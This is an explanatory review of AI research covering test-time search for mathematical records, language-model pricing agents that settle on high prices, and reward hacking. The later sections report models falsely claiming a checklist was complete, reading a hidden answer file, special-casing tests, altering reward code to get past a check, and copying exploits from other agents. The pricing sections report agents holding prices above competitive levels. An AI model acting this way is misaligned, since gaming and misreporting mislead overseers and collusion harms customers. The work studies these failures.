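In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue that the basic limit of this kind of search is that the archive can improve the prompts but not the model. They compare the model to a student who never internalises the ideas behind an assignment. They expect this limit to matter especially for discovery, because a new result requires ideas that the training data doesn't contain.

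The TTT-Discover method keeps an archive of solutions but also trains the model on its attempts at the problem. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, the software picks eight solutions from the archive, and the model writes 64 programs starting from each. After the verifier scores all 512 programs, the software updates a small set of weights added to the model. A run costs about $500.

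Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

for each starting solution, where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one policy always earns 0.5, while another earns 1 in one attempt out of a hundred and otherwise earns nothing. The first has a much higher average, 0.5 against 0.01. With β = 10, however, the first scores 5.0 and the second 5.4, so training favours the risky policy. The software likewise rates an archived solution by the best result it has led to, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely used.

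TTT-Discover lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It also set a record on the first of two autocorrelation problems, which concern what happens when a function is combined with a shifted mirror image of itself. Its search on that problem again looks like composition, because it started with gradient methods, switched to linear programming similar to earlier human work, and then learned to focus on the constraints closest to their limits.

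The method also worked outside mathematics. In a competition to speed up a calculation on graphics chips, its program took 1,161 microseconds on one chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method did not set a record on the second autocorrelation problem or beat the best human entry in another chip competition.

### Storing the experience as text

Nine months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replied with *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, which replaces the weight updates with written notes. In Test-Time Memory Evolution, the same fixed model writes both the programs and the notes. The method keeps two memories, which start empty and change every two steps.

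Guideline Memory holds up to 24 guidelines, which are practical lessons from successes and failures. Each consists of a situation, an explanation of it and a recommended action. For example, one guideline is that a particular random-number function doesn't accept a data type as an argument, so the model should convert the output afterwards. The software drops a guideline if the model hasn't proposed it again within 20 steps.

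Strategy Memory holds ideas that have raised a score:

1. When a new program scores higher than its parent (the archived program it started from), the model compares the two and writes a note on the idea behind the change. The note may not mention function names, so that it also applies to programs with different code.
2. The model groups notes that share an idea. It writes one entry for each group, describing the idea, the ways in which programs have used it, and when each way is suitable.
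3. For each new parent, the model picks an entry that could improve it. Among equally promising entries, it prefers one that no other parent has received in that step.
4. The model turns the entry into a short instruction for that particular program.

One note from the first autocorrelation problem is to average the gradients for all the points where a curve reaches its maximum, instead of using only one. Half of the new programs follow an instruction like this, and the other half follow only the guidelines. If no note suits the parent program, the model proposes a new idea.

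The table gives the best scores. All rows except the last use gpt-oss-120b and 25,600 programs. Lower is better for the first two problems, and higher is better for the third.

| Method | Erdős | Autocorrelation 1 | Autocorrelation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programs, no archive | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| Archive only | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| Archive and weight updates | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
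| Archive and memory | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

Liu and colleagues also tested two smaller models and a second search framework, ThetaEvolve. Memory scored better than weight updates in all nine comparisons across five mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's fixed model still has the best score in the table on the second autocorrelation problem.

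With Qwen3-8B, memory also reduced computation by 82.8% to 84.6% and running time by 47.7% to 58.4%, excluding the time the verifier took. On the first autocorrelation problem, computation fell from 29.5 to 4.5 billion billion operations. These figures include the calls that maintain and use the memory. Liu and colleagues measured the savings only on this 8-billion-weight model, not on gpt-oss-120b, which produced the best scores.

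### How far the comparison can be trusted

Liu and colleagues ran the archive-only and memory searches themselves but took the weight-update scores from the original papers. On the Erdős problem, the memory search found the best upper bound, by a margin of 0.000014. Even an improvement that small is a mathematical advance, since anyone can verify the tighter bound. But it is weak evidence about which method is better, because two runs of the same method can differ by more.

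*EVOLUTION FINE-TUNING* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an open reproduction of TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B. It reached 0.380956 on the Erdős problem, compared with 0.380932 in the original paper. The difference is nearly five times the margin by which memory beat the original score with that model. The reproduced score is almost identical to the 0.380957 that Liu and colleagues got with neither memory nor weight updates.

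The table shows that the archive helped considerably on the autocorrelation problems, but on the Erdős problem, programs generated independently did better than the same number generated with an archive. The reason could be luck, a difference in set-up, or an archive that led the search into a dead end.

If each comparison were a coin toss, nine wins out of nine would have a 1 in 512 chance, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a difference in set-up could favor the same side in many of the comparisons. For example, the two groups ran gpt-oss-120b on different serving software.

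The memory method also changes how the software steers the search, by giving half of the programs an explicit instruction and spreading different ideas across the parents. This steering might help even if the ideas didn't come from past attempts. Liu and colleagues did not test this by keeping the steering and replacing the stored strategies with arbitrary ones, but they did remove each memory in turn. Removing either one changed the score by at most 0.000003 on the Erdős problem and eliminated about nine tenths or more of the gain on the first autocorrelation problem.

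Combining memory with weight updates on Qwen3-8B scored 0.944141 on the second autocorrelation problem, below the 0.944771 for the search with neither. Either the two methods interfere or the variation between runs is as large as the effects. On ordinary agent tasks, combining retained attempts with weight updates helped slightly.

Fixed weights did not prevent record results on these problems. There is good evidence that memory saves computing, at least for the smaller model, but only weak evidence that it finds better solutions. The evidence is also limited to mathematics, and Liu and colleagues did not test memory on the chip programs, where weight updates had made a large difference. Yuksekgonul and colleagues are right that a fixed model can't internalise what the search finds, but writing the findings down may be enough for a single problem. As Lee and colleagues point out, methods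 that update the weights use the new weights for only one search anyway.

### What the model, archive and verifier contribute

Yuksekgonul and colleagues varied the archive and the weight updates separately on the chip competition. The table shows the fastest program's running time in microseconds.

| | Starting afresh each time | Starting from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
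| Weight updates | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The archive alone cut the time by more than 60%, while weight updates alone cut it by less than 2%. Weight updates helped a lot only when the model could build on earlier programs. Each figure is the best result from one run, but the differences are far larger than those on the Erdős problem.

An archive can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a construction requires five improvements, and each new program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next one. A model that had to make all five in one program would succeed about once in 10^15 attempts. If the verifier detects each improvement and the archive saves it, the search needs about 1,000 attempts per improvement, or 5,000 in total. The search can therefore reach a program that the model would almost never write from an empty history.

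This search works only if the score rises with each improvement. A verifier that reports only success or failure doesn't measure partial progress. FunSearch works best with graded scores for correct programs, and TTT-Discover requires them. Some changes lower the score before they lead to a higher one, which is one reason to keep a varied archive rather than only the current best program.

The verifier and archive can only select among changes that the model proposes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see the model mainly as a source of varied, valid programs with occasional good ideas, and they found that the exact choice of model mattered little. Later results suggest that the model can limit what the search finds. On one programming-contest problem, Lee and colleagues found that a base model kept using one method, which adjusts one unknown at a time. After training on successful changes from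 searches on other problems, the model combined methods from several fields, including recommender systems and numerical optimisation.

The weights stayed fixed during both searches, so the difference came from the earlier training. On that contest problem, the 9-billion-weight model scored 55 out of 100 without this training and 86 with it. But the account of the repeated strategy is a single case study, and an 8-billion-weight model gained almost nothing on average across six contest problems. Still, if a model always proposes the same idea, the archive contains no other ideas to combine with it.

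Liu and colleagues counted programs that combined an idea from their parent with one already tried in a different line of descent. With memory, these made up 24.7% of the programs chosen as parents on the second autocorrelation problem, compared with 18.6% with weight updates. On the first autocorrelation problem, the shares were 10.2% and 8.2%. This is good evidence that ideas moved between branches of the search, although the same combinations may have appeared in the model's training data.

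The system can also split the work between two models. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model during the search to suggest changes, and a large fixed model turns them into programs. On a shape-packing problem, this method cost about 58% less than training the large model directly and scored nearly as well (83.2 against 83.7).

People contribute substantially to these automated searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. In other work with FunSearch, on how fast cap sets grow with the number of digits, researchers noticed a symmetry in one of its programs and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2184 to 2.2202. A record by such a system is therefore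 weak evidence about what its model could do alone. Lee and colleagues similarly credit gains with fixed weights to the model and the surrounding framework together.

An agent that rereads its own history usually sees its failures as well as its successes, and in earlier experiments, seeing a bad program made a model more likely to write that program again. FunSearch's archive, by contrast, can keep bad programs out of the context, so the model doesn't have to work out from a score what to avoid. FunSearch can also switch to another line of attempts when one gets stuck, whereas a single agent carries its past attempts into the next one. And a search succeeds if one attempt in thousands works, while a deployed agent has to act well most of the time.

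FunSearch's new bin-packing rule also exists outside the archive and the language model that wrote it, so anyone can run it without either.

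## Pricing agents that settle on high prices

A seller's profit depends on its rivals' prices, which the rivals can change in response to what the seller does, whereas a program's score in a mathematical search doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on the same fixed model set prices against each other for 300 periods. Prices settled well above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents to cooperate and they couldn't talk to each other. The August 2026 version of the paper also tests a newer model.

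The researchers call this algorithmic collusion in a broad sense that requires no agreement, only high prices that nobody designed the algorithms to produce.

### The market and the agents

The setting is repeated price competition, which economists also call Bertrand competition. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and both choose their prices at the same time in every period. Customers buy one of the products or nothing. Firm 1 sells

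q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units and earns a profit of (p₁ − 1)q₁. The final 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing.

The competitive price here is 1.47, at which each firm earns 22.29 per period. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 per period from each. Higher prices would lose too many customers.

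The agents don't receive the demand formula. In each period, the model's context contains:

- the instructions, the production cost and a price above which nobody will buy
- both firms' prices for up to the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits
- two short files, for plans and insights, that the agent wrote in the previous period

The model then writes down its observations, rewrites both files and names a price. It carries only the files and the market record from one period to the next. Its instructions don't mention that the rival is a program or when the game will end. The agents can communicate only through their prices. The model's developer doesn't train on their queries, so information can't pass between them through the weights.

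Fish and colleagues compared two instruction texts. Both make long-run profit the top priority and ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The *profit text* adds only that the agent should not undermine profitability. The *sales text* allows risky or aggressive experiments, mentions that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident.

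### Prices and profits

The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs for each text. With the sales text, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6 per firm, both about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the profit text, prices were clearly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

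Missing knowledge did not cause the difference. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents with each text answered yes in 20 out of 20 samples. GPT-4 could also find a good price when it had the market to itself, earning 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of periods after the first hundred.

In one sample record, the two firms' prices converged quickly under a variant of the instructions that also told the agent to watch its competitor. In period 4, the agent charged 1.75 against the rival's 2.50 and earned 52.90. The rival then lowered its price over several periods, and by period 8 both firms charged 1.85 and each earned 33.35, almost the monopoly profit.

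In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, set to reason at length. They used only the profit text, so the result doesn't show whether wording still matters as much. The average price was 1.79 (median 1.72) and the average profit was 27.19 (median 29.19), which they describe as about halfway between the two benchmarks. If both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. The lower profit means prices varied considerably between runs, firms or periods, so the newer model did not keep prices high very efficiently.

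### Why punishing a price cut takes a history

A standard explanation for high prices without an agreement is that each seller expects a price cut to trigger a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one period, but the rival then lowers its price too, and both earn 2 per period from then on.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor d, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Cooperation is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, or 10/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 18 + 2d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if

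10 ≥ 18(1 − d) + 2d, which gives d ≥ 0.5.

At d = 0.3, cooperation is worth 14.3 and undercutting 18.9, so a seller should undercut. At d = 0.8, the values are 50 and 26, so it should cooperate. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. For cooperation to hold, both sellers' d must be at least the gain from undercutting (18 − 10) divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the price-war profit (18 − 2), which is 0.5 here.

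In Fish and colleagues' market, a firm whose rival charges the monopoly price can earn about 41.2 by lowering its own price to 1.66. If both firms then return to competitive profits of 22.29, the threshold discount factor is about 0.39. Even a fairly impatient seller would do better to keep its price high, provided that the rival would respond this way.

Punishing a rival's price cut takes several steps and depends on history, because a seller has to observe the cut before it can respond. If a seller chose each price without any history, its rival could undercut it without consequences. The threat of punishment also works only if the sellers expect that another period may follow. If both knew which period was the last, both would undercut in it, since neither could be punished afterward. The threat would then fail in the period before as well, because both sellers would undercut in the last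 period whatever happened, and so on back to the first period.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues looked for this pattern with a regression that predicts an agent's price from both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit text, the coefficient was 0.103 for the rival's last price and 0.484 for the agent's own. So if the rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period, the agent lowers its own by about 0.010 in the next period, 0.005 in the one after, and so on. With the sales text, the coefficients were only 0.022 and 0.280, and the one for the rival's price was barely distinguishable from zero.

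The researchers regard this as consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods and are steeper where prices are higher. But the regression coefficient alone doesn't show that the agents were punishing price cuts, because a seller that cares only about the current period should also lower its price when its rival does. In this market, that seller's best reply to a cut of 0.10 is a cut of about 0.04, four times as much as the agents made. Short-sighted replies can't explain the high prices, however, because such a seller would eventually reach the competitive price of 1.47.

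The measured response also looks too weak to deter undercutting. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price for one period gains about 7.4. If its rival then reacts as the regression predicts, it loses only about 2.6 over all later periods. The agents might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut than to the small changes that dominate the data, but the regression can't show this.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit text again led to higher prices, and 76% of runs ended above the competitive level. With the sales text, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Agents responded less strongly to their rival with the profit text (coefficient 0.077) than with the sales text (0.165), the reverse of the original result. This counts against the idea that steeper punishment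 keeps prices high.

Experiments on patience support the theory somewhat better. Keppo and colleagues told agents based on a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model which discount factor to use. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled on a price of 1.80, while two with a factor of 0 settled on the competitive price of 1.47. Fish and colleagues had instead told their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, without specifying a discount factor. This left prices almost unchanged at 1.685, but that isn't evidence against the theory, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit.

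### Implanting a different plan

Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mention price wars among 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. These sentences were more common with the profit text. This is only a correlation, since the text could affect the plans and the prices separately.

The researchers therefore used a method they call implantation, which would be impossible with human subjects:

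1. They reset a finished run to its state just before a chosen period, with the market record intact.
2. They replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars from another run and erased its insights.
3. They had the model set a price and compared it with the price in the original run.

Fish and colleagues did this with three sentences in all 42 runs, for both agents and for periods 2 to 13, which gives 3,024 comparisons. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. The increase was 0.058 with the sales text and 0.020 with the profit text. The researchers suggest that agents with the profit text already tended to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention price wars.

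When the researchers implanted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights might also have changed prices, but the researchers erased them in the same way for both sets of sentences, so the erasure can't explain the difference of 0.077 between the two. The weights and the market record were also the same, so this difference is good evidence that what the agent writes in one period affects its price in the next.

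The experiment doesn't isolate the fear of a price war as the cause, because all three sentences also contain direct advice about prices. One begins "Avoid drastic price drops", and a model that follows this advice will charge more whatever reason comes after it. Implanting the advice with and without the mention of a price war would test whether the mention itself raises prices.

It is also unclear how much of the final price this mechanism explains. The average increase is less than a fifth of the gap between the sales-text price and the competitive price. The researchers measured the effect only on the next price and only near the start of each run, while the high prices were measured in the last 50 periods. Small changes could build up if each high price encourages another, but the researchers didn't track them that far.

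### Which parts of the history matter

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what information about past periods agents could see. Much of their work uses a harsher market, in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that used the full record, including the rival's prices, to set a price every period still kept prices high. When agents saw only summaries of their own results and chose a probability for each price every 25 or 50 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

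These two designs differ in several ways, so the researchers also changed one feature at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues'. Prices stayed high when the agents were asked for probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with summaries, lowered the agents' prices more than any other single change. The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers ran each version only five times, and results varied widely when they changed the information the agents received.

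The theory predicts this kind of effect because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. According to a second result from Keppo and colleagues, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival notices a cut only half the time. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough to sustain high prices. Real agents can partly infer a cut from their own lost sales, so hiding the rival's prices makes punishment harder but not impossible.

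The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents had full records and could see rival prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and couldn't see rival prices. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes can be incomplete or unfaithful, so they don't treat the notes as direct evidence of how the model chose its price.

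### Recalled from training or worked out in the market?

Textbooks and business news discuss price wars at length, and GPT-4's training data presumably included such texts. Fish and colleagues can't trace the behaviour to its source because nobody can yet reliably attribute a model's output to particular training documents. They note that published work on collusion, including their own paper, could make later models more likely to price this way. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether their agents reason their way to high prices or retrieve the approach from training data.

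A few extra words in the prompt changed prices substantially without telling the agents anything new, which suggests that the agents were selecting among strategies they already knew. Wording had a similar effect in repeated auctions. Bidders reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders reminded that higher bids win more often.

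The particular prices can't have come from training in the same way, however, because the agents had to learn about demand and their rival from the record. An agent with the profit text charged less when it faced an agent with the sales text than when it faced a copy of itself. Its weights and instructions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the rival had done.

Programs can learn to keep prices high without knowledge from text. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each price has been, also learned to sustain high prices with punishments that fade over time. But these programs had to update their tables over a long training period. The language-model agents reached high prices within 300 periods with fixed weights, which is easier to explain if they already knew the general approach.

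The agents therefore most likely select a familiar approach and fill in the details from their interaction history, much as the regression networks applied one general procedure to new numbers. Testing the agents on a disguised version of the game, with no mention of prices or competitors, would help show how much they depend on their training text.

### When the agents differ

Two firms in a real market are unlikely to use the same model, instructions and data. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the sales text charged less than its rival and earned more. A firm therefore has a reason to switch to the sales text, and prices would fall if it did.

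Keppo and colleagues varied other differences, with ten runs for each pairing. Agents were patient (d = 0.95) unless the table says otherwise.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one with d = 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
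| One agent, one Q-learning program with a fixed table | 1.51 | 2% |
| One model with 32 billion weights, one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |

Most of these differences reduced prices considerably, but a difference in model size did not. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the larger model kept a fairly steady price and the smaller one gradually moved towards it. In the pairs with a Q-learning program, prices did not stabilise within 1,000 periods, and the table gives the lower of their two final prices.

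The researchers also conclude that collusion breaks up as the number of sellers grows. Average prices were 2.00 with three agents, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, but the researchers compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so average prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. The five agents never settled on a stable price, but on average they still priced above that level.

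The results also depend on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition, two patient agents charged 2.31, a price well above the monopoly level that would earn each firm only about 24 per period, hardly more than under competition. The mixed pairs charged 2.00 and 2.09, also above the monopoly price, so differences in patience or data lowered prices but didn't bring them near the competitive level. Two agents with d = 0 charged about 1.05, although even a completely short-sighted seller's best price in this market is always above 1.25. These agents respond to patience in the direction the theory predicts, but their prices look more like exaggerated reactions to the instructions than skilled strategy.

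### Bringing prices down

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. When Keppo and colleagues told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices for two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Customers would benefit, but each firm would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit and so would have little reason to adopt the instruction. The researchers also doubt that a regulator could check whether a firm had adopted it.

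Garra compared three measures, with seven runs per condition. The table shows average prices for the two DeepSeek agents.

| Measure | Profit text | Sales text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages deducted from profits | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The third seller had the largest effect. It set random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47 and did not respond to the agents. Adding a seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, which explains part of the drop, but both averages ended below 1.38. Garra notes that a regulator would need to add a real firm to the market to do this, and that prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily a good target.

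The software applied the damages by lowering the profits recorded in the agents' history. In each period, it estimated the probability that a regulator would detect overpricing, multiplied it by the firm's accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the result from the agent's recorded profit. It didn't tell the agents about the penalty, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they had worked it out. With the profit text, prices still fell almost to the competitive level. Garra calls the results exploratory, and with so few runs, the ranking of the two milder measures could easily change.

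## Reward hacking that arises or spreads through context

Garra's pricing agents charged less when software lowered the profits recorded in their history. A score in the context can steer an agent this way even if the score is wrong. Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, for instance by making a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. It is best known from reinforcement learning, but Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that choosing among a model's outputs or revising its prompt can exploit the same scoring mistakes.

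An agent with fixed weights can find an exploit through its own repeated attempts or adopt one from material that another agent produced.

### Essays that the judge overrates

The early evidence on repeated attempts comes from models that are now old. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used two copies of a model to revise 23 college application essays written by people. One copy gave feedback and a score from 1 to 10 based on a written rubric, the other revised the essay, and the loop ran five times. Three human annotators scored each version, and none of them saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

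When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the annotators' scores levelled off and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising on only one rubric item, grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but less, and the annotators' scores rose again in the later GPT-4 rounds.

A second judge, the same model as the first, saw only the current essay and not the earlier rounds. For GPT-3.5, its scores stayed close to the annotators'. The inflated scores therefore depended on the first judge seeing the earlier rounds, not on the revised essays alone. This fits poorly with one explanation Pan and colleagues suggest, in which author and judge share blind spots and drift towards essays that both misjudge, because the second judge should have had the same blind spots.

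There was a clear gap between the judge's and the annotators' scores when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. The gap was not statistically significant when the numbers differed, but it may still be real, since each setting had only 23 essays. The researchers also didn't compare five revisions with five independent rewrites, so it is unclear whether revising did worse than starting over.

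In a related experiment by Alexander Pan and others, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The toxicity was a side effect that the score didn't measure.

### Reflecting on a low reward

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) compared repeated attempts with independent ones. In their main task, a user asked the model to check whether everything on a list had been done before an expensive experiment began, and to record the answer in a file. The model had been responsible for some items that were not done, and it was now too late to do them. The honest answer earned −1, and falsely claiming that the list was complete earned 1. After each low reward, the software showed the model its score and prompted it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with the whole history in its context.

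GPT-4o-mini never made the false claim in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did so in 2% of sequences with reflection. The first result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt. If each sequence allowed ten attempts, as in the paper's runs with this model on other tasks, ten independent attempts would have produced a false claim at most about 0.3% of the time. On that assumption, reflection raised the rate about sevenfold or more. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%, although the researchers ran only 32 sequences with each o1 model.

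This is good evidence that the history made the false claim more likely, but not that it produced a new strategy. The model could always give either answer, so a change in which one it selects isn't a new strategy. The task offered no honest way to earn the reward, so once the model learned that its honest answer had scored badly and was told to do better, it had little to try except the false claim. The independent attempts included neither the reward nor the instruction to reflect, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

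A harder task came closer to requiring composition, because the agent had to alter the code that calculated its reward and also get past a check meant to catch such changes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did this through reflection alone. GPT-4o-mini succeeded a few times after McKee-Reid and colleagues trained it further on high-scoring attempts it had found through reflection, but that training changed its weights.

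### Newer models that keep their record

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row with the full record of earlier games in their context. The researchers left the answer in a file the agent could find and counted reading it as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such series. They often played several games before first reading the file, and an agent that had read it once almost always read it again. Two other models never read it.

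Even if an agent first hacks late in a series, its history may not be the cause. An agent with a constant 5% chance of reading the file in each game would read it at least once in 40% of ten-game series, and the first time would often come after several games. Roth and colleagues didn't compare these series with ten games that each started from a blank history. The repetition is harder to explain by chance, but a simple explanation is that the record now shows where the file is.

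*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents repeatedly optimising code raised the measured score without improving on the real task in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a set of programs for graphics chips, and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. These rates don't by themselves show that the agents' histories caused the problem, because picking the best of many independent programs by the same faulty score could also produce it.

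### Code that follows a wrong test

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sometimes gave a model false feedback on programming problems by swapping the expected outputs of two tests. If a program should double a number, for example, the tests might demand 6 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 3. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed, which could be correct or false. It could revise the program up to eight times, and correct, hidden tests measured the program's real quality.

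Across 184 altered problems, all six models did worse on the hidden tests after revising their programs. For most, the largest drop came with the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse on these problems, although it kept improving on the unaltered ones. GPT-5 often changed its program to satisfy a false test, then reversed the change when a correct test appeared.

The researchers didn't run a matching set of independent attempts, but the first attempt can stand in for them. A ninth program worse than the first therefore suggests that the history did harm. One further-trained version of Qwen3 8B fell from 47.0% on its first program to 41.4% on its ninth. This comparison uses the last program, not the best of the nine.

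It is debatable how much of this is reward hacking. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the errors, and its labels agreed with theirs in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, 40% to 70% of the errors were programs that had drifted from the stated problem. A model that reinterprets a problem because a test contradicts it may be treating the test as correct, as a human programmer might. Writing special cases for particular tests is a clearer example of hacking. The researchers call such special cases relatively rare, but they made up 435 of the 855 errors of the further-trained Qwen3 model.

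Training on examples with false feedback reduced that model's errors from 855 to 85. Its accuracy on the altered problems then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the revisions instead of falling. But it did slightly worse on a separate set of ordinary problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

### Copying an exploit from another agent's code

An agent can pick up an exploit from another agent's work instead of discovering one itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first created agents that reliably hack. They trained open models on invented documents about testing software and its weaknesses, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning on programming problems whose tests the models could defeat by exploiting those weaknesses. They used two of the resulting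 models as the sources of exploits, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion weights and the other on Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

The targets were fourteen models without this training, and their weights stayed fixed. Each received a new problem along with 3, 5 or 10 programs that a source had written for other problems. The prompt presented these as the team's earlier solutions, all of which had passed the automated tests. The target had one attempt at the new problem, without feedback. A program counted as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the exploits couldn't defeat. The researchers inspected 400 programs counted as hacks and confirmed that all of them were hacks.

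The table gives the percentage of the targets' programs that were hacks.

| Target | Qwen source, 3 examples | Qwen source, 5 examples | Qwen source, 10 examples | Gemma source, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
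| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The other six targets, all open models, stayed at or below 1.1% with either source. Hu and colleagues also drew examples from source models whose training had left out either the invented documents or the reinforcement learning, and which therefore rarely hacked. With these examples, the targets' rates were at most 2.1%. The prompt was the same, so the exploits in the examples must have caused most of the effect.

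Targets copied the exploit from the Qwen source more often than the one from the Gemma source, probably because the Qwen exploit looked like ordinary supporting code for tests, while the Gemma exploit looked out of place in a solution. A target must also be able to use the exploit and be inclined to do so. The weaker open models may lack the ability, but that probably doesn't explain the low copying rate of a model as strong as GPT-5.5. The experiment doesn't show what in training made Claude Opus 5 so much less likely than Opus 4.7 to copy the exploit.

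Adopting an exploit this way is imitation and doesn't show that the target model could have invented it. The exploit was already in the context, it worked on any problem, and the prompt endorsed the programs that contained it. Models that reread their own attempts also reproduced programs they had seen, even bad ones. The source model hadn't invented the exploit from its context either, because it had learned about the exploit from training documents.

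### Plans, feedback and shared records

In another experiment, a planner model wrote instructions and a target model wrote the program, with up to 16 attempts and the test results after each failure. With an ordinary planner, no target produced a known exploit on more than 1.0% of problems. When the Qwen source did the planning and revised its plan after each failure, Llama 3.3 70B, which had almost never copied an exploit from example code, produced one on 40.9% of problems, compared with 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

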